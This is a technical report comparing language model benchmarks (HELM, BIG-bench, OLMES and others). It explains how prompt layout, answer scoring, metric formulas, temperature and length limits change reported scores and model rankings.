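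### HELM and BIG-bench compared

| | BIG-bench | HELM in 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses | Anyone may propose a task, and organisers review it | A team of about 50, led from Stanford |
| Size | 204 tasks | 42 scenarios |
| What is left out | No target for coverage, so nothing to check the tasks against | A published list of gaps |
| Depth per use | One preferred metric per task | Up to seven metrics on each core scenario |
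| Cost | Too much for Anthropic's engineers, who gave up on a full run | $38,001 and about 19,500 GPU hours for 30 models |
| Main cause of ageing | Models come to solve the tasks, or learn the public answers | The same, and APIs stop supplying what the metrics need |

This difference matters in practice to someone with a particular use in mind. A hospital that wants summaries of clinical notes can learn from HELM's documentation that its two summarisation datasets contain only news, and that clinical text is among the stated gaps. With BIG-bench, the hospital would have to search the tasks to find out whether any came close. HELM also provides more information about the uses it does cover, such as whether a model remains accurate when the input contains typing errors.

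BIG-bench's tasks are more varied than HELM's. HELM took its tasks from the programme of a research conference, which would not have led to emoji riddles or proverbs in Swahili. A small team also has a narrower range of experience than BIG-bench's several hundred contributors. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that many influential benchmarks come from privileged institutions such as Stanford, and that a small part of the research community directs everybody else's work.

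The two approaches can be combined, with a community proposing the tasks and a taxonomy showing which uses they cover. In 2022, HELM's software could already run all of BIG-bench's scenarios and compute metrics other than accuracy for them. Evaluation would still be expensive, since each new task has to be run on every model in the comparison.

### How well the taxonomy shows the gaps

"Holistic Evaluation of Language Models" says that a taxonomy makes omissions visible, which is largely true for tasks. The list of tasks drawn from the conference included dialogue, but HELM left dialogue and other interactive tasks to a companion project. OpenAI released ChatGPT within weeks of HELM, and conversation became one of the main uses of language models. Readers could see from the taxonomy that HELM did not test it.

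The list of tasks was still limited by what researchers had studied. Companies were already selling language models for writing advertising copy, a task no conference track covered. Liang and colleagues discuss this gap, which they knew of from looking at the market. They accept that nobody can list all the tasks in advance, because people only think of some once the technology exists.

The taxonomy is weaker on domains. The team found it too complicated to list them all, so the datasets can't be checked against a complete list, and the stated gaps depend on what the team remembered. For example, they write that HELM has no coverage of biomedical, financial, educational or customer-service text, but RAFT, one of the core scenarios, includes a task of sorting bank customers' questions into 77 categories and another of spotting adverse drug effects. The team had evidently not checked the warning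 against their own datasets, though it is sound in practice, because a couple of small classification tasks are not much coverage.

Languages got the least attention. HELM tested only English, on the grounds that most of the models were built mainly for English. At least three of them, BLOOM, GLM and YaLM, had substantial training in other languages, but HELM did not measure how well they performed in those languages. Liang and colleagues call the lack of other languages a clear area for improvement and mention Fula, a West African language with more than 65 million speakers and hardly any datasets. This gap would be obvious without any taxonomy, though.

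The selection also involved value judgements. The team decided which tasks were "user-facing", and later called leaving out data-to-text generation an oversight. Their fairness tests compare Standard American English with African American English and replace terms for race and for two genders. The tests don't cover caste in India, age or social class, all of which the team lists as missing. The choice of metrics depended on access as well as importance. Privacy may matter more to a hospital than bias in word counts, but the seven metrics exclude it because the team could not measure it from outside.

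Liang and colleagues call their priorities "deeply subjective". Publishing the priorities doesn't make them less subjective, but it lets critics dispute specific choices. For example, someone who thinks translation matters more than sentiment analysis can point to the step where the team removed translation.

### HELM Lite

In December 2023, Liang, Mai and colleagues introduced a smaller suite in *HELM Lite*. They renamed the original HELM Classic and described it as "quite heavyweight". They kept five of the 16 core scenarios: NarrativeQA, OpenBookQA, MMLU and two versions of NaturalQuestions, which consists of questions that people typed into Google. They added medical exam questions, legal tasks and translation into English, and included two sets of mathematics problems.

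The team also dropped most of the metrics. They could no longer measure calibration because the APIs for many newer models did not return probabilities. They left out the tests with typos and changes of dialect because the results had correlated well with accuracy. They dropped information retrieval because it was very expensive, as the model has to judge every candidate passage in a separate query. They left out safety because they planned a separate benchmark for it.

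HELM Lite has one accuracy metric per scenario, much like the suites that HELM's creators had criticised a year earlier. They could not avoid losing calibration. Their argument about correlation is weaker, because it holds on average and the extra metrics were originally meant to find the exceptions. TNLG v2's collapse was on NarrativeQA, which is still in HELM Lite, and a similar failure would now go unnoticed.

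The team also saved effort within the scenarios by using only 5 of LegalBench's 162 tasks and, as in HELM Classic, 5 of MMLU's 57 subjects. They used one set of solved examples per test instead of three. Liang and colleagues expected individual results to vary more but hoped the overall results would remain stable. They ranked the models by mean win rate, which measures how often a model beats the others. They again listed what was missing, this time safety, open-ended instructions, dialogue, and images.

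### From one suite to many leaderboards

The team filled several of these gaps with separate leaderboards. Stanford CRFM's *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* (2024), published in May, gave results for all 57 subjects. The safety leaderboard followed in November. According to Stanford CRFM's *HELM Safety* (2024), researchers had published 102 safety benchmarks since 2018, but evaluations of the leading models had used only 12 of them by March 2024.

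A common set of safety tests makes models easier to compare, but it measures safety separately from accuracy. The first HELM paper had objected to this separation and argued for measuring toxicity and bias in the same scenarios as accuracy, so that nobody would treat them as secondary and trade-offs would be easy to see.

Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of helm* lists five scenarios in HELM Capabilities, the general leaderboard of 2025: GPQA (difficult science questions), MMLU-Pro (a harder version of MMLU), IFEval (following precise instructions), WildBench (requests from real chatbot users) and Omni-MATH (olympiad-level mathematics). None of the original 16 core scenarios is among them, but two of the five address the gap in instruction following that HELM Lite left.

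Partners outside the university influenced some later additions. The luxury-goods company LVMH collaborated on a leaderboard for long documents in September 2025, funded by an industry affiliate programme, according to Stanford CRFM (2025). The leaderboard ranks models in nearly the same order as HELM Capabilities, with a rank correlation of 0.90 where 1 would be identical, which suggests it adds little for somebody who only wants a ranking. It does show that models still do poorly on particular tasks. The best one scored only 0.256 on a test that requires finding and repeating one of several similar passages in a long conversation.

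Stanford CRFM's *HELM Arabic* (December 2025), a leaderboard of seven Arabic benchmarks, partly answers the old complaint about HELM's focus on English. CRFM produced it with the company Arabic.AI, whose model LLM-X came first overall and on six of the seven benchmarks. The evaluators switched off step-by-step "thinking" where they could and excluded models that cannot work without it, which kept out some possible competitors. They published all the requests and responses, so outsiders can check the scores. Readers of the ranking should still know that Arabic.AI was not a neutral partner.

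The project also expanded beyond text. Stanford CRFM lists versions for image generation, for models that take images or audio, and for medical tasks. By then HELM was more a set of tools with many separate leaderboards than a single overview of the field, and readers had to work out for themselves what the whole collection covered.

### The upkeep of a "living" benchmark

Like BIG-bench's organisers, HELM's creators called their suite a living benchmark and promised continual updates. Their design made updates expensive, because keeping the grid of results complete requires running every new model on all the scenarios and every new scenario on all the models. With 30 models, one more scenario means at least 30 more runs. Providers also withdraw old models, which then can't be tested on new scenarios. HELM Lite's first version included only one of the original 30 models, text-davinci-002,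 so there was little basis for comparing the results of 2022 with those of 2023.

The team found one way to reduce the cost. In June 2025 they added adaptive testing to HELM, a method that chooses questions to suit the model. It relies on the Rasch model, a formula from the theory of educational tests, which gives each language model an ability θ and each question a difficulty b:

probability of a correct answer = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − b))

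If ability and difficulty are equal, the probability of a correct answer is 50%. If ability is 3 points higher, the probability is about 95%, and the evaluator learns almost nothing from a correct answer. The software therefore keeps choosing questions whose difficulty is close to the model's estimated ability. Stanford CRFM estimated the difficulties from the results of 183 models on more than 78,000 questions. In a trial on CivilComments with Llama 3.1 8B, a small Meta model that was not used in those estimates, adaptive testing estimated ability more accurately than the same number of random questions.

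The saving applies mainly to established benchmarks. Before the software can choose among a new benchmark's questions, somebody has to run many models on them to measure their difficulty. As models improve, adding new questions to a living benchmark matters more than using the old ones efficiently.

HELM entered maintenance mode on 1 June 2026, three and a half years after its launch. Its volunteer maintainers still accept "notable" new models and scenarios into the software, such as those that are widely used or come from a peer-reviewed publication. Stanford CRFM warns that changes to outside APIs may break existing scenarios, and advises users to test them first. The official leaderboards remain online, but anyone who wants to compare a later model with those listed has to run the scenarios independently.

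## Prompts, few-shot examples and answer scoring

In 2023, Meta's model LLaMA 65B scored 63.7% on MMLU in some tests and 48.8% on Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models, although the questions were the same. Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* traces the gap to differences in the software that built the prompts and scored the answers.

Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard used lm-evaluation-harness to score models on MMLU. The LLaMA team had adapted the code published by MMLU's creators at Berkeley, and HELM had its own implementation. Hugging Face ran eight models through all three implementations.

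### One question, three implementations

One MMLU question asks how the 2008 financial crisis affected America's international reputation. The correct option is A, "It damaged support for the US model of political economy and capitalism". All three implementations put five solved examples before the question and end the prompt with "Answer:", but they differ in other ways.

| | Original code | HELM | lm-evaluation-harness (January 2023) |
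|---|---|---|---|
| Opening line | Names the subject, US foreign policy | The same, with an extra space | None |
| Before the question | Nothing | "Question:" | "Question:" |
| Before the options | Nothing | Nothing | "Choices:" |
| The model's answer is | The most probable of the four letters | The most probable token in the whole vocabulary | The most probable full option, letter and text together |

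Suppose the correct answer is A, and after "Answer:" a model gives the token "The" a probability of 0.30, "A" 0.25 and "B" 0.15 (these numbers are invented). The original code compares only the four answer letters, so it marks the model correct. HELM takes the most probable token overall, which is "The", and marks the model wrong. The harness multiplies the probability of each letter by the probability of the option text that follows it. If the option text has a probability of 0.2 after "A" and 0.5 after "B", then A gets 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.05 and B gets 0.15 × 0.5 = 0.075, so the harness selects B and marks the model wrong.

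The five solved examples make stray tokens such as "The" unlikely, which is probably why the original code and HELM agree so closely on LLaMA 65B. Most of the 15-point gap seems to come from scoring the full text of the options. In the forum thread *Why MMLU is so much lower than the results reported*, the person who implemented MMLU for the LLaMA paper posted a sample prompt that also had no subject line, so its absence is unlikely to have lowered the score by 15 points.

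The thread also mentions that five examples and a long question may not fit in a model's context window. When they didn't fit, the LLaMA team's software cut off the start of the prompt, so the model saw fewer examples. Cutting off the end instead would remove the question.

Hugging Face's results show that the models' order changed as well as their scores. One commenter in the thread had expected the order to stay the same because every model on the leaderboard got the same prompt, and argued that the absolute numbers therefore hardly mattered. The table gives the scores of six of the eight models, in percent.

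| Model | Original code | HELM | lm-evaluation-harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 65B | 63.6 | 63.7 | 48.8 |
| LLaMA 30B | 58.4 | 58.3 | 45.7 |
| Falcon 40B | 55.8 | 57.1 | 52.7 |
| LLaMA 7B | 35.1 | 33.9 | 34.2 |
| GPT-NeoX 20B | 26.2 | 25.6 | 33.3 |
| Falcon 7B | 25.4 | 27.8 | 35.0 |

Falcon 40B ranks third under the first two methods and first under the harness. The weakest models score close to chance (25%) under the first two but gain several points under the harness, while LLaMA 65B loses 15 points. Contributors to the harness then rewrote its MMLU task to match the original code, and Hugging Face began rerunning the leaderboard.

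### Options listed together or scored separately

Holistic Evaluation of Language Models (HELM) compares three formats for multiple-choice questions. In the first, the prompt lists all the options and the model chooses a letter. In the second, each option is put in a separate prompt and the probabilities are compared. The third is the same as the second, but corrects for how probable each option is without the question.

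On HellaSwag, OPT 175B scored 79.1% with the options in separate prompts, 54.8% with the correction, and 30.2% with the options listed together. All six models in the test did best with separate prompts and worst with the list. According to Liang and colleagues, the separate prompts had no solved examples and the joint prompt had five, so the format may not account for the whole 49-point gap. Solved examples usually help, though, and here the version with examples did worse.

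A HellaSwag item is an unfinished passage with possible continuations as options. Scoring each continuation separately is close to what a base model does in training, which is to predict the next piece of text. When the options are listed together, the model has to compare them, connect the best one to its letter, and then predict that letter. OPT scored 79.1% with separate scoring, so it could usually tell which continuation was most plausible. It scored 30.2% with the list, barely above chance, evidently because it had trouble with the letters.

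On OpenBookQA, the elementary science benchmark, the best format depended on the model.

| Model | Options listed together | Separate prompts | Separate prompts with correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT 175B | 30.9 | 44.6 | 58.6 |
| Anthropic-LM 52B | 69.6 | 44.4 | 55.8 |

With separate prompts, Anthropic's model and OPT score within 3 points of each other. With a list, Anthropic's model leads by almost 39 points. When each model gets its best format, the lead is 11 points. Anthropic's model, unlike OPT, had further training on human feedback, which may have taught it to handle exam-style questions. The other four models followed OPT's pattern. Liang and colleagues concluded that giving every model the same format is not obviously fair. The same question arises with model access and agent software.

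Liang and colleagues also found that scores depend on the wording around the question. With one version of the prompt, Anthropic's model scored 67.3% on NaturalQuestions with a source passage, while BLOOM, a 176-billion-parameter open model, fell from about 60% to 8.5%. GLM, a 130-billion-parameter model from Tsinghua University, got its best scores on all four scenarios tested with a prompt that began "I am an expert AI assistant". Liang and colleagues suspect that some of these effects come from how each model splits the prompt into tokens.

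### Layout and the choice of examples

HELM's creators described their changes to the prompt as fairly arbitrary. In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) varied the layout systematically and kept the words the same. They described each template by its parts, such as the label before a text ("Passage"), the separator after the label (a colon or a dash), capitalization, spacing and numbering style. For example, "Passage: … Answer: …" and "PASSAGE - … ANSWER - …" are two layouts with the same meaning.

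They took 53 classification and multiple-choice tasks, drew ten layouts at random for each, and kept the solved examples and their order fixed. For each model and task they computed the spread:

spread = highest accuracy among the layouts − lowest accuracy among the layouts

The median spread between the best and worst of ten prompt layouts was 7.5 points. For the three LLaMA-2 models, a fifth of the tasks always had a spread of at least 15 points, and the largest spread, for LLaMA-2-13B, was 76 points. Larger models, additional training on instructions and more solved examples did not remove the effect. Trying more layouts cannot shrink the spread, so ten layouts give a lower bound. Two evaluators who each pick a sensible layout will usually differ by less, because the spread compares the extremes.

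Changing the prompt layout sometimes reversed which model scored higher. When either LLaMA-2-13B or LLaMA-2-70B led by at least 2 points in one layout, the other led by at least 2 points in a different layout 14% of the time. Both leads were statistically significant in 76% of these reversals. A layout that was good for one model was often poor for another, so evaluators can't solve the problem by using the same layout for every model.

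Testing hundreds of layouts on every question would cost too much, so Sclar and colleagues wrote FormatSpread, a program that selects which layouts to test as results come in. It keeps a running estimate of each layout's accuracy, with wide uncertainty for layouts it has hardly tested. To find the best layout, it repeatedly draws a random value from every estimate, tests the layout with the highest draw on a small batch of questions, and updates that layout's estimate. It uses half its budget on this search and the other half to find the worst layout. With 320 layouts for GPT-3.5, at an average cost of under $10 per task, the median gap in accuracy between the best and worst layouts was 6.4 points and the largest was 56.

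The choice of solved examples mattered less in most cases. HELM ran each test with three random sets of examples and took the difference between the best and worst result. On a scale from 0 to 1, the median difference across scenarios was under 0.03 for 24 of 28 models. The choice mattered more on NaturalQuestions with a source passage, where the median difference across models was 0.17. On that scenario, OpenAI's davinci model scored 0.376, 0.611 and 0.636 with the three sets.

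Liang and colleagues also varied the number of examples in the prompt from 0 to 16. The first example helped a lot, and some models scored 0% without one. News summarisation was the exception, perhaps because models imitated poor reference summaries. Further examples gave inconsistent gains.

There is less evidence on the order of the examples. Sclar and colleagues held it constant, citing a 2022 study by Lu and colleagues as evidence that order affects a model's output. Hugging Face noted that MMLU implementations can present the same five examples in different orders but did not test the effect, so it is unknown how much order contributed to the LLaMA gap.

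### How much of the variation comes from the scoring

Sclar and colleagues scored most of their results by comparing the probabilities of the options, which leaves open whether a change of template makes the model worse at the task or only affects the scoring. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) tested seven models on six benchmarks with 12 templates each. They scored the answers conventionally, using option probabilities or fixed rules for extracting an answer, and also had a language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, judge whether each reply matched the correct answer.

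On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, Google's Gemma 2 9B scored from 25% to 90% with the conventional scoring method, depending on the prompt template. The standard deviation across templates was 28 points with that method and 0.5 points with Gemini as the judge. Using Gemini as the judge also raised the average rank correlation between pairs of templates for four open models, from 0.30 to 0.92 on ARC-Challenge but only from 0.15 to 0.50 on GPQA Diamond.

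On MATH, a set of competition problems, the conventional scoring method was already about as stable as the language-model judge. The conventional method uses software that recognises equivalent expressions, so it can accept a correct answer in an unexpected form. Better scoring rules can therefore remove much of the variation without a language-model judge. Replacing the judge with GPT-4o-mini on ARC-Challenge made little difference.

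Hua and colleagues conclude that much of the prompt sensitivity in earlier studies is an artefact of scoring. Their evidence is good for average scores but weaker for individual answers. Human annotators checked one model's replies to 50 questions per benchmark under all 12 templates. Only 73% of the questions got the same verdict every time, and on GPQA Diamond 52% did. A model can get different questions right under different templates and still have almost the same total.

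### Reversing a ranking by changing the settings

In *SafetyRepro*, Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026) asked how often an evaluator could reverse the ranking of two models using ordinary settings. They tested three open models, Qwen2.5 7B, Mistral 7B and Yi 1.5 9B, on five safety-related benchmarks. TruthfulQA tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods, BBQ and CrowS-Pairs test social bias, ToxiGen covers implicit hate speech, and XSTest checks whether a model refuses harmless requests.

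The settings were four templates, three decoding settings, three numbers of solved examples (0, 3 and 5) and two scoring methods (written answers and option probabilities). The probability method works with only one decoding setting, so there are 4 × 3 × 3 = 36 combinations for written answers and 4 × 3 = 12 for probabilities, which makes 48 in total. CrowS-Pairs can be scored only by option probabilities, so it has 12 combinations. The full grid has 612 results.

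For each pair of models A and B, Li and colleagues counted the combinations in which A scored higher and those in which B did. Their measure is

flip rate = min(number where A leads, number where B leads) / number of combinations

It is 0 if one model never loses and can be at most 0.5. The table shows the least stable pair on each benchmark.

| Benchmark | Combinations | Combinations that go against the majority | Orders of the three models that occur, out of 6 |
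|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 48 | 23 (47.9%) | 5 |
| BBQ | 48 | 21 (43.8%) | 4 |
| ToxiGen | 48 | 17 (35.4%) | 5 |
| XSTest | 48 | 14 (29.2%) | 6 |
| CrowS-Pairs | 12 | 3 (25.0%) | 3 |

On XSTest, an evaluator could get any of the six possible orders of the three models, though one appears only with the most random decoding setting. On TruthfulQA, much of the instability comes from the scoring method. All 12 probability-based combinations give the same order, while the written answers alone have a flip rate of 36%.

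The flip rate counts any lead, however small, and each benchmark had fewer than 300 questions, so some reversals are probably due to chance. Li and colleagues checked this in part by rerunning four TruthfulQA combinations on random subsets of the questions, and the models ranked in the same order. The models were small and were run in a compressed 4-bit form to fit on consumer hardware, so we can't infer from these results how often the order of much stronger models would change.

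In the same study, Li and colleagues in effect repeated the LLaMA comparison with newer software. They ran Qwen2.5 7B through lm-evaluation-harness, HELM and Inspect with the same nominal settings: no solved examples, the most probable token at each step, and 300 questions. The scores differed by up to 21.7 points on TruthfulQA and 22.7 on BBQ, so three years after the LLaMA comparison, the name of a benchmark and the usual settings were still not enough to reproduce a score. Each package scored the options in its own way and drew its own sample of questions, and the study doesn't show how much each difference contributed.

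### OLMES: fixing the template, the examples and the scoring rule

One response is to agree on a standard that fixes every detail in advance. *OLMES* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) sets one out for ten multiple-choice benchmarks. Gu and colleagues began by collecting published scores on ARC-Challenge. The table shows some of these scores, with the settings as far as they could establish them. The "letters" format lists the options and has the model choose one, while "cloze" leaves the list out.

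| Source | Solved examples | Format | Correction for length | Mistral 7B | Llama 2 13B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open LLM Leaderboard | 25 | Cloze | Per character | 60.0 | 59.4 | 60.2 |
| Llama 2 paper | 0 | Cloze | Per character | – | 49.4 | – |
| Mistral 7B paper | 0 | Unclear, perhaps cloze | Unclear | 55.5 | 48.8 | – |
| Falcon paper | 0 | Cloze | Unclear, perhaps per character | 54.9 | 49.4 | – |
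| Llama 3 model card | 25 | Letters | None | – | 67.6 | 78.6 |
| OLMES | 5 | Letters | None | 78.6 | 67.3 | 79.3 |

The three models score about the same on the leaderboard, but Llama 2 13B is more than 10 points behind the other two when the models answer by letter. Llama 3's 78.6% in its model card is 23 points higher than Mistral's 55.5% in its own paper, but the gap is less than 1 point under OLMES.

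OLMES uses "Question:" and "Answer:" in nearly all its templates. It puts a space before each option's letter so that the letter in the list is the same token as the letter in the answer, because many models treat "A" at the start of a line and "A" after a space as different tokens. The team picked five fixed examples by hand from each benchmark's training questions and balanced the correct letters, since a model given four examples with the answer A might lean towards A. For most benchmarks with more than 1,500 questions, OLMES uses a fixed random sample of 1,000. Gu and colleagues argue that differences in prompt format would usually outweigh the precision gained from more questions.

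The cloze format also needs a rule for scoring options of different lengths. Gu and colleagues compared four rules on 15 base models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. Dividing by the number of characters was best for all 15 on HellaSwag, and correcting for the option's probability without the question was best for all 15 on OpenBookQA. On MMLU, one of these rules was best for seven models and the other for eight. OLMES therefore fixes one rule per benchmark, which on average lowers scores by at most about 1 point compared with choosing the best rule for each model.

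OLMES includes both the letter and cloze formats because neither works for all base models. Small models, and larger ones early in training, often can't use the list of letters and score near chance, so their scores are a poor measure of their knowledge. Cloze scores are more informative for these models. But the cloze format can't properly handle an option such as "none of the above", whose probability as a continuation has little to do with whether it is right, and it understates the ability of stronger models. For ARC-Challenge, OLMES reports letter-format scores for Mistral 7B, Llama 2 13B and Llama 3 8B, and cloze scores for four weaker models, including Llama 2 7B.

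Two numbers in the same OLMES column can therefore come from different procedures. Llama 2 7B gets 54.2% with cloze, and Llama 2 13B gets 67.3% with letters. The Llama 3 model card, which uses letters for both, reports 53.7% and 67.6%, about the same gap. On the leaderboard, which uses cloze for both, the gap is only 6 points. Part of the larger model's advantage seems to come from its ability to answer by letter, and whether that should count depends on what the benchmark is meant to measure.

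OLMES is a good solution for the models it covers, because every choice is public and most have a stated reason. It does not settle how to test chatbots, which evaluators usually score by their written answers (*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, 2025).

### One metric name, two formulas

Even with identical prompts and identical model outputs, two programs can report different numbers under the same name. Perplexity is a common example. It measures how well a model predicts a text, and lower is better. The software adds up the negative log probability of every token to get the total loss L, divides by the length of the text, and takes the exponential. The length can be a number of tokens or a number of words:

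perplexity per token = e^(L / number of tokens)

perplexity per word = e^(L / number of words)

Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026), in *Every Eval Ever*, compared the two on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles.

| Model | Per token | Per word |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 5.47 | 8.79 |
| OPT-6.7B | 10.86 | 12.29 |

Both columns are computed from the same total loss for each model, so the ratio of their logarithms gives the number of tokens per word. This is ln 8.79 / ln 5.47, or about 1.28, for Llama-2-7B and about 1.05 for OPT-6.7B. Llama splits the text into more pieces, each easier to predict on average, which lowers its perplexity per token. Llama's perplexity is half of OPT's per token but nearly three quarters of OPT's per word, so the choice of formula changes how large its advantage looks.

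Researchers often use perplexity to check whether compressing a model has damaged it. The evaluation script for GPTQ, a compression method, reports perplexity per token, while lm-evaluation-harness reports it per word and per byte. Someone who compresses Llama-2-7B and compares a per-word perplexity of 8.79 from the harness with a published per-token figure of 5.47 would conclude that compression had seriously damaged the model, even if it had done no damage.

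### Recent reasoning models

Most of the large effects found so far involve base models or small chatbots, and scoring methods that evaluators now rarely use for the leading models. A model that reasons at length before answering has more chance to work out what the question requires, whatever the template. Epoch AI tried different prompts and temperatures on GPQA Diamond with OpenAI's open model gpt-oss, set to high reasoning effort. Average scores ranged from 74% to 80%, and the differences were not statistically significant. Repeated runs with a single implementation varied about as much.

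With 198 questions, 6 points is only 12 questions, so the test could easily have missed a real effect of a few points. But it makes an effect as large as LLaMA 65B's very unlikely in this case.

*Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), Nvidia's report on a small reasoning model, has a more precise test of how much the prompt affects scores. The developers varied the wording, the amount of instruction, the position of the problem in the prompt and the answer format. They averaged eight runs of each prompt, which removes much of the randomness between runs, and computed the standard deviation of those averages. On GPQA, the standard deviation was 0.42 points for Nvidia's model, 0.59 for a reasoning version of Qwen3 30B and 1.91 for gpt-oss 20B. On three other benchmarks, of general knowledge, mathematics and programming, no model exceeded 1.5 points. Nvidia had an interest in showing that its own model was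 stable, but its two competitors were fairly stable too. Still, a standard deviation of 1.91 can mean a gap of several points between the best and worst prompts, which is enough to change the order of two closely matched models.

*CombEval* (2026) tests models on counting problems and on reworded versions with the same answers. Average accuracy was similar on the original and reworded problems. For DeepSeek-V3.2, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Flash, the share of problems answered correctly in both versions was noticeably lower than the accuracy on either version. For the newer GPT-5.5, it was only 0.76% lower. Some of this gap may be random, since a model can give different answers to the same prompt. Hua and colleagues' data show a similar pattern, with stable overall scores and less stable individual answers. The pattern seems to fade in stronger models.

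The main evidence on the other side comes from *Brittlebench*, by Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues at Meta (2026). They changed the prompts of popular benchmarks without changing the correct answers. They added typos and extra spaces, put quotation marks or blank lines around the prompt, inserted personas or emotional phrases, and had GPT-4o paraphrase the questions. The table shows how many points scores dropped from the original to the worst result within each type of change, averaged over six multiple-choice benchmarks.

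| Model | Typos and spacing | Characters around the prompt | Added text | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Qwen3 32B | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

Among six open models, a single change altered the ranking in 63% of cases. Quotation marks and blank lines disturbed the order most.

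Romanou and colleagues also measured how much of the variation in a model's results comes from the changes to the prompt. They split the variance of the right and wrong answers into two parts:

total variance = variance between questions + average variance within a question

If a model answers one question correctly in all four versions and another in only two of four, the variance between the questions is 0.0625 and the average variance within them is 0.125. The prompt's share of the total variance is 0.125/0.1875, or 67%. In the study, this share was about half for most of the open models and more than a quarter for the two commercial ones. The study ran each version only once, so these figures include any randomness in the model's answers and are upper bounds on the prompt's share. A high share can also occur with a small drop in accuracy, because a model that gets nearly everything right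 has little total variance.

These results conflict with Epoch AI's and Nvidia's less than they seem to. The largest drops for the two commercial models come from typos and broken spacing, which matter to people who type carelessly but don't differ between evaluators' templates. The table also reports the worst result of each type instead of a typical one. Paraphrasing and characters around the prompt are closer to the differences between real templates, and Claude lost less than 2 points from either. GPT-5 lost 5.7 points from paraphrasing, which is harder to reconcile with Epoch AI's and Nvidia's results.

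The amount of reasoning may explain part of the difference. GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning, a setting that Romanou and colleagues say many evaluators choose to save money, whereas gpt-oss ran with high effort in Epoch AI's test. But when Romanou and colleagues had Claude write out its reasoning, typos, missing words and extra spaces still lowered its score by 2.4 points, compared with 2.8 without the reasoning. *Brittlebench* has no results for GPT-5 at high effort, so it is unclear whether more reasoning would have reduced the drop in its score.

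## Decoding settings and statistical error

Two evaluators who use the same prompts and scoring rule can still get different scores, because a written answer also depends on the decoding settings and usually on chance. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) reports the settings that the developers of 21 open reasoning models used on AIME 2024, a set of 30 problems from an American mathematics competition. Temperatures ranged from 0 to 0.7 and length limits from 3,000 to 32,768 tokens. Some developers ran the problems once, while others ran them 64 times and averaged the results.

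### Temperature

Sampling at temperature T changes each token's probability p to a value proportional to p^(1/T). If a model answers a two-option question with a single letter and gives the correct letter a probability of 0.6, it is right 60% of the time at a temperature of 1. At 0.5, the two probabilities become proportional to 0.6² = 0.36 and 0.4² = 0.16, so the model is right 0.36/0.52 = 69% of the time. At 0, it always picks the more likely letter, so it is always right. If the wrong letter has the probability of 0.6 instead, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0 reduces accuracy from 40% to 0%. A lower temperature therefore helps on some questions and hurts on others, and a model that reasons at length samples thousands of tokens this way before it reaches an answer.

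Hochlehnert and colleagues tried temperatures from 0 to 1 on nine models with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters, using three mathematics benchmarks. A model's average score changed by up to 15 points. Varying top-p, which restricts the choice to the most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to a given share, changed it by up to 8 points. Higher temperatures tended to give better scores that varied more from run to run. The researchers recommend testing each model at its own best setting. But with only 30 problems, the best score among eleven temperatures is partly due to chance, so an evaluator should choose the temperature using other questions.

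Evaluators can't always use the same temperature for every model. *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) requested 0.5 throughout, but OpenAI's gpt-5-nano and gpt-5.2 accept only their default of 1.0.

### Length limits and reasoning effort

If the length limit cuts off a reply before its answer, the item counts as wrong. In *Inference for Reasoning Models*, Verma (2026) measured this effect by running a small model, Qwen3-8B, on the 1,319 school arithmetic problems in the GSM8K test set and changing only the limit.

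| Limit in tokens | Accuracy (%) | Replies cut off (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 2.3 | 100.0 |
| 128 | 4.9 | 99.1 |
| 256 | 51.6 | 59.2 |
| 512 | 92.0 | 3.0 |
| 1,024 | 93.2 | 0.2 |

With a limit of 256 tokens, only 40.8% of the replies were complete but 51.6% of the answers were right, so in at least a tenth of cases the model must have stated the right answer before the software cut it off. Raising the limit from 1,024 to 4,096 tokens hardly mattered, as runs at the two limits agreed on 99.47% of the answers.

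A limit on reply length that suits one benchmark can sharply lower scores on another. *DiffAdapt* (2025) reports that Qwen3-4B's longest replies under a generous limit were about 1,500 tokens on GSM8K and 18,000 on AIME 2024. *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026) reports that cutting a similar model's limit from about 8,000 tokens to 2,048 lowered its average accuracy from 62.4% to 31.9%.

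Whether a cut-off reply should count as wrong depends on what the evaluator wants to know. In the legal-document tests in *Same Scores, Different Decisions* (2026), 17 replies used all 32,768 tokens on reasoning and never gave an answer. The paper counts them as failures because it measures how often a single attempt gives a usable decision. An evaluator who wants to know whether the model can solve the problem at all should raise the token limit and rerun those items. Readers need to know the share of cut-off replies in both cases, and Verma recommends reporting it with every score.

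Reasoning models need especially generous token limits. When Verma turned on Qwen3-8B's thinking mode and kept the limit at 256 tokens, every reply hit the limit before the reasoning ended, and accuracy was 8.4%. Many of these models have a reasoning-effort setting, often low, medium or high, which influences how long they reason. More reasoning usually helps on hard problems if the limit leaves room for it. xAI's *Grok 3 Beta* (2025) lists 75.4% on GPQA for Grok 3 with reasoning off and 84.6% with it on, though majority voting may also have raised the second figure. An evaluator who leaves the effort setting blank gets the provider's default, and developers don't share a definition of "high".

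### Scoring several answers to one question

Because a model's answers vary, evaluators often collect several answers to each question. They can average the scores, take a majority vote, or check whether any answer is right. The table shows what to expect from five independent answers to a two-option question, first when the model answers it correctly 60% of the time and then when it does so 40% of the time.

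| Measure | 60% question | 40% question |
|---|---|---|
| One answer | 60% | 40% |
| Average of five | 60% | 40% |
| Majority vote of five | 68% | 32% |
| At least one right in five | 99% | 92% |

For the 60% question, the majority is right if three, four or five of the answers are right:

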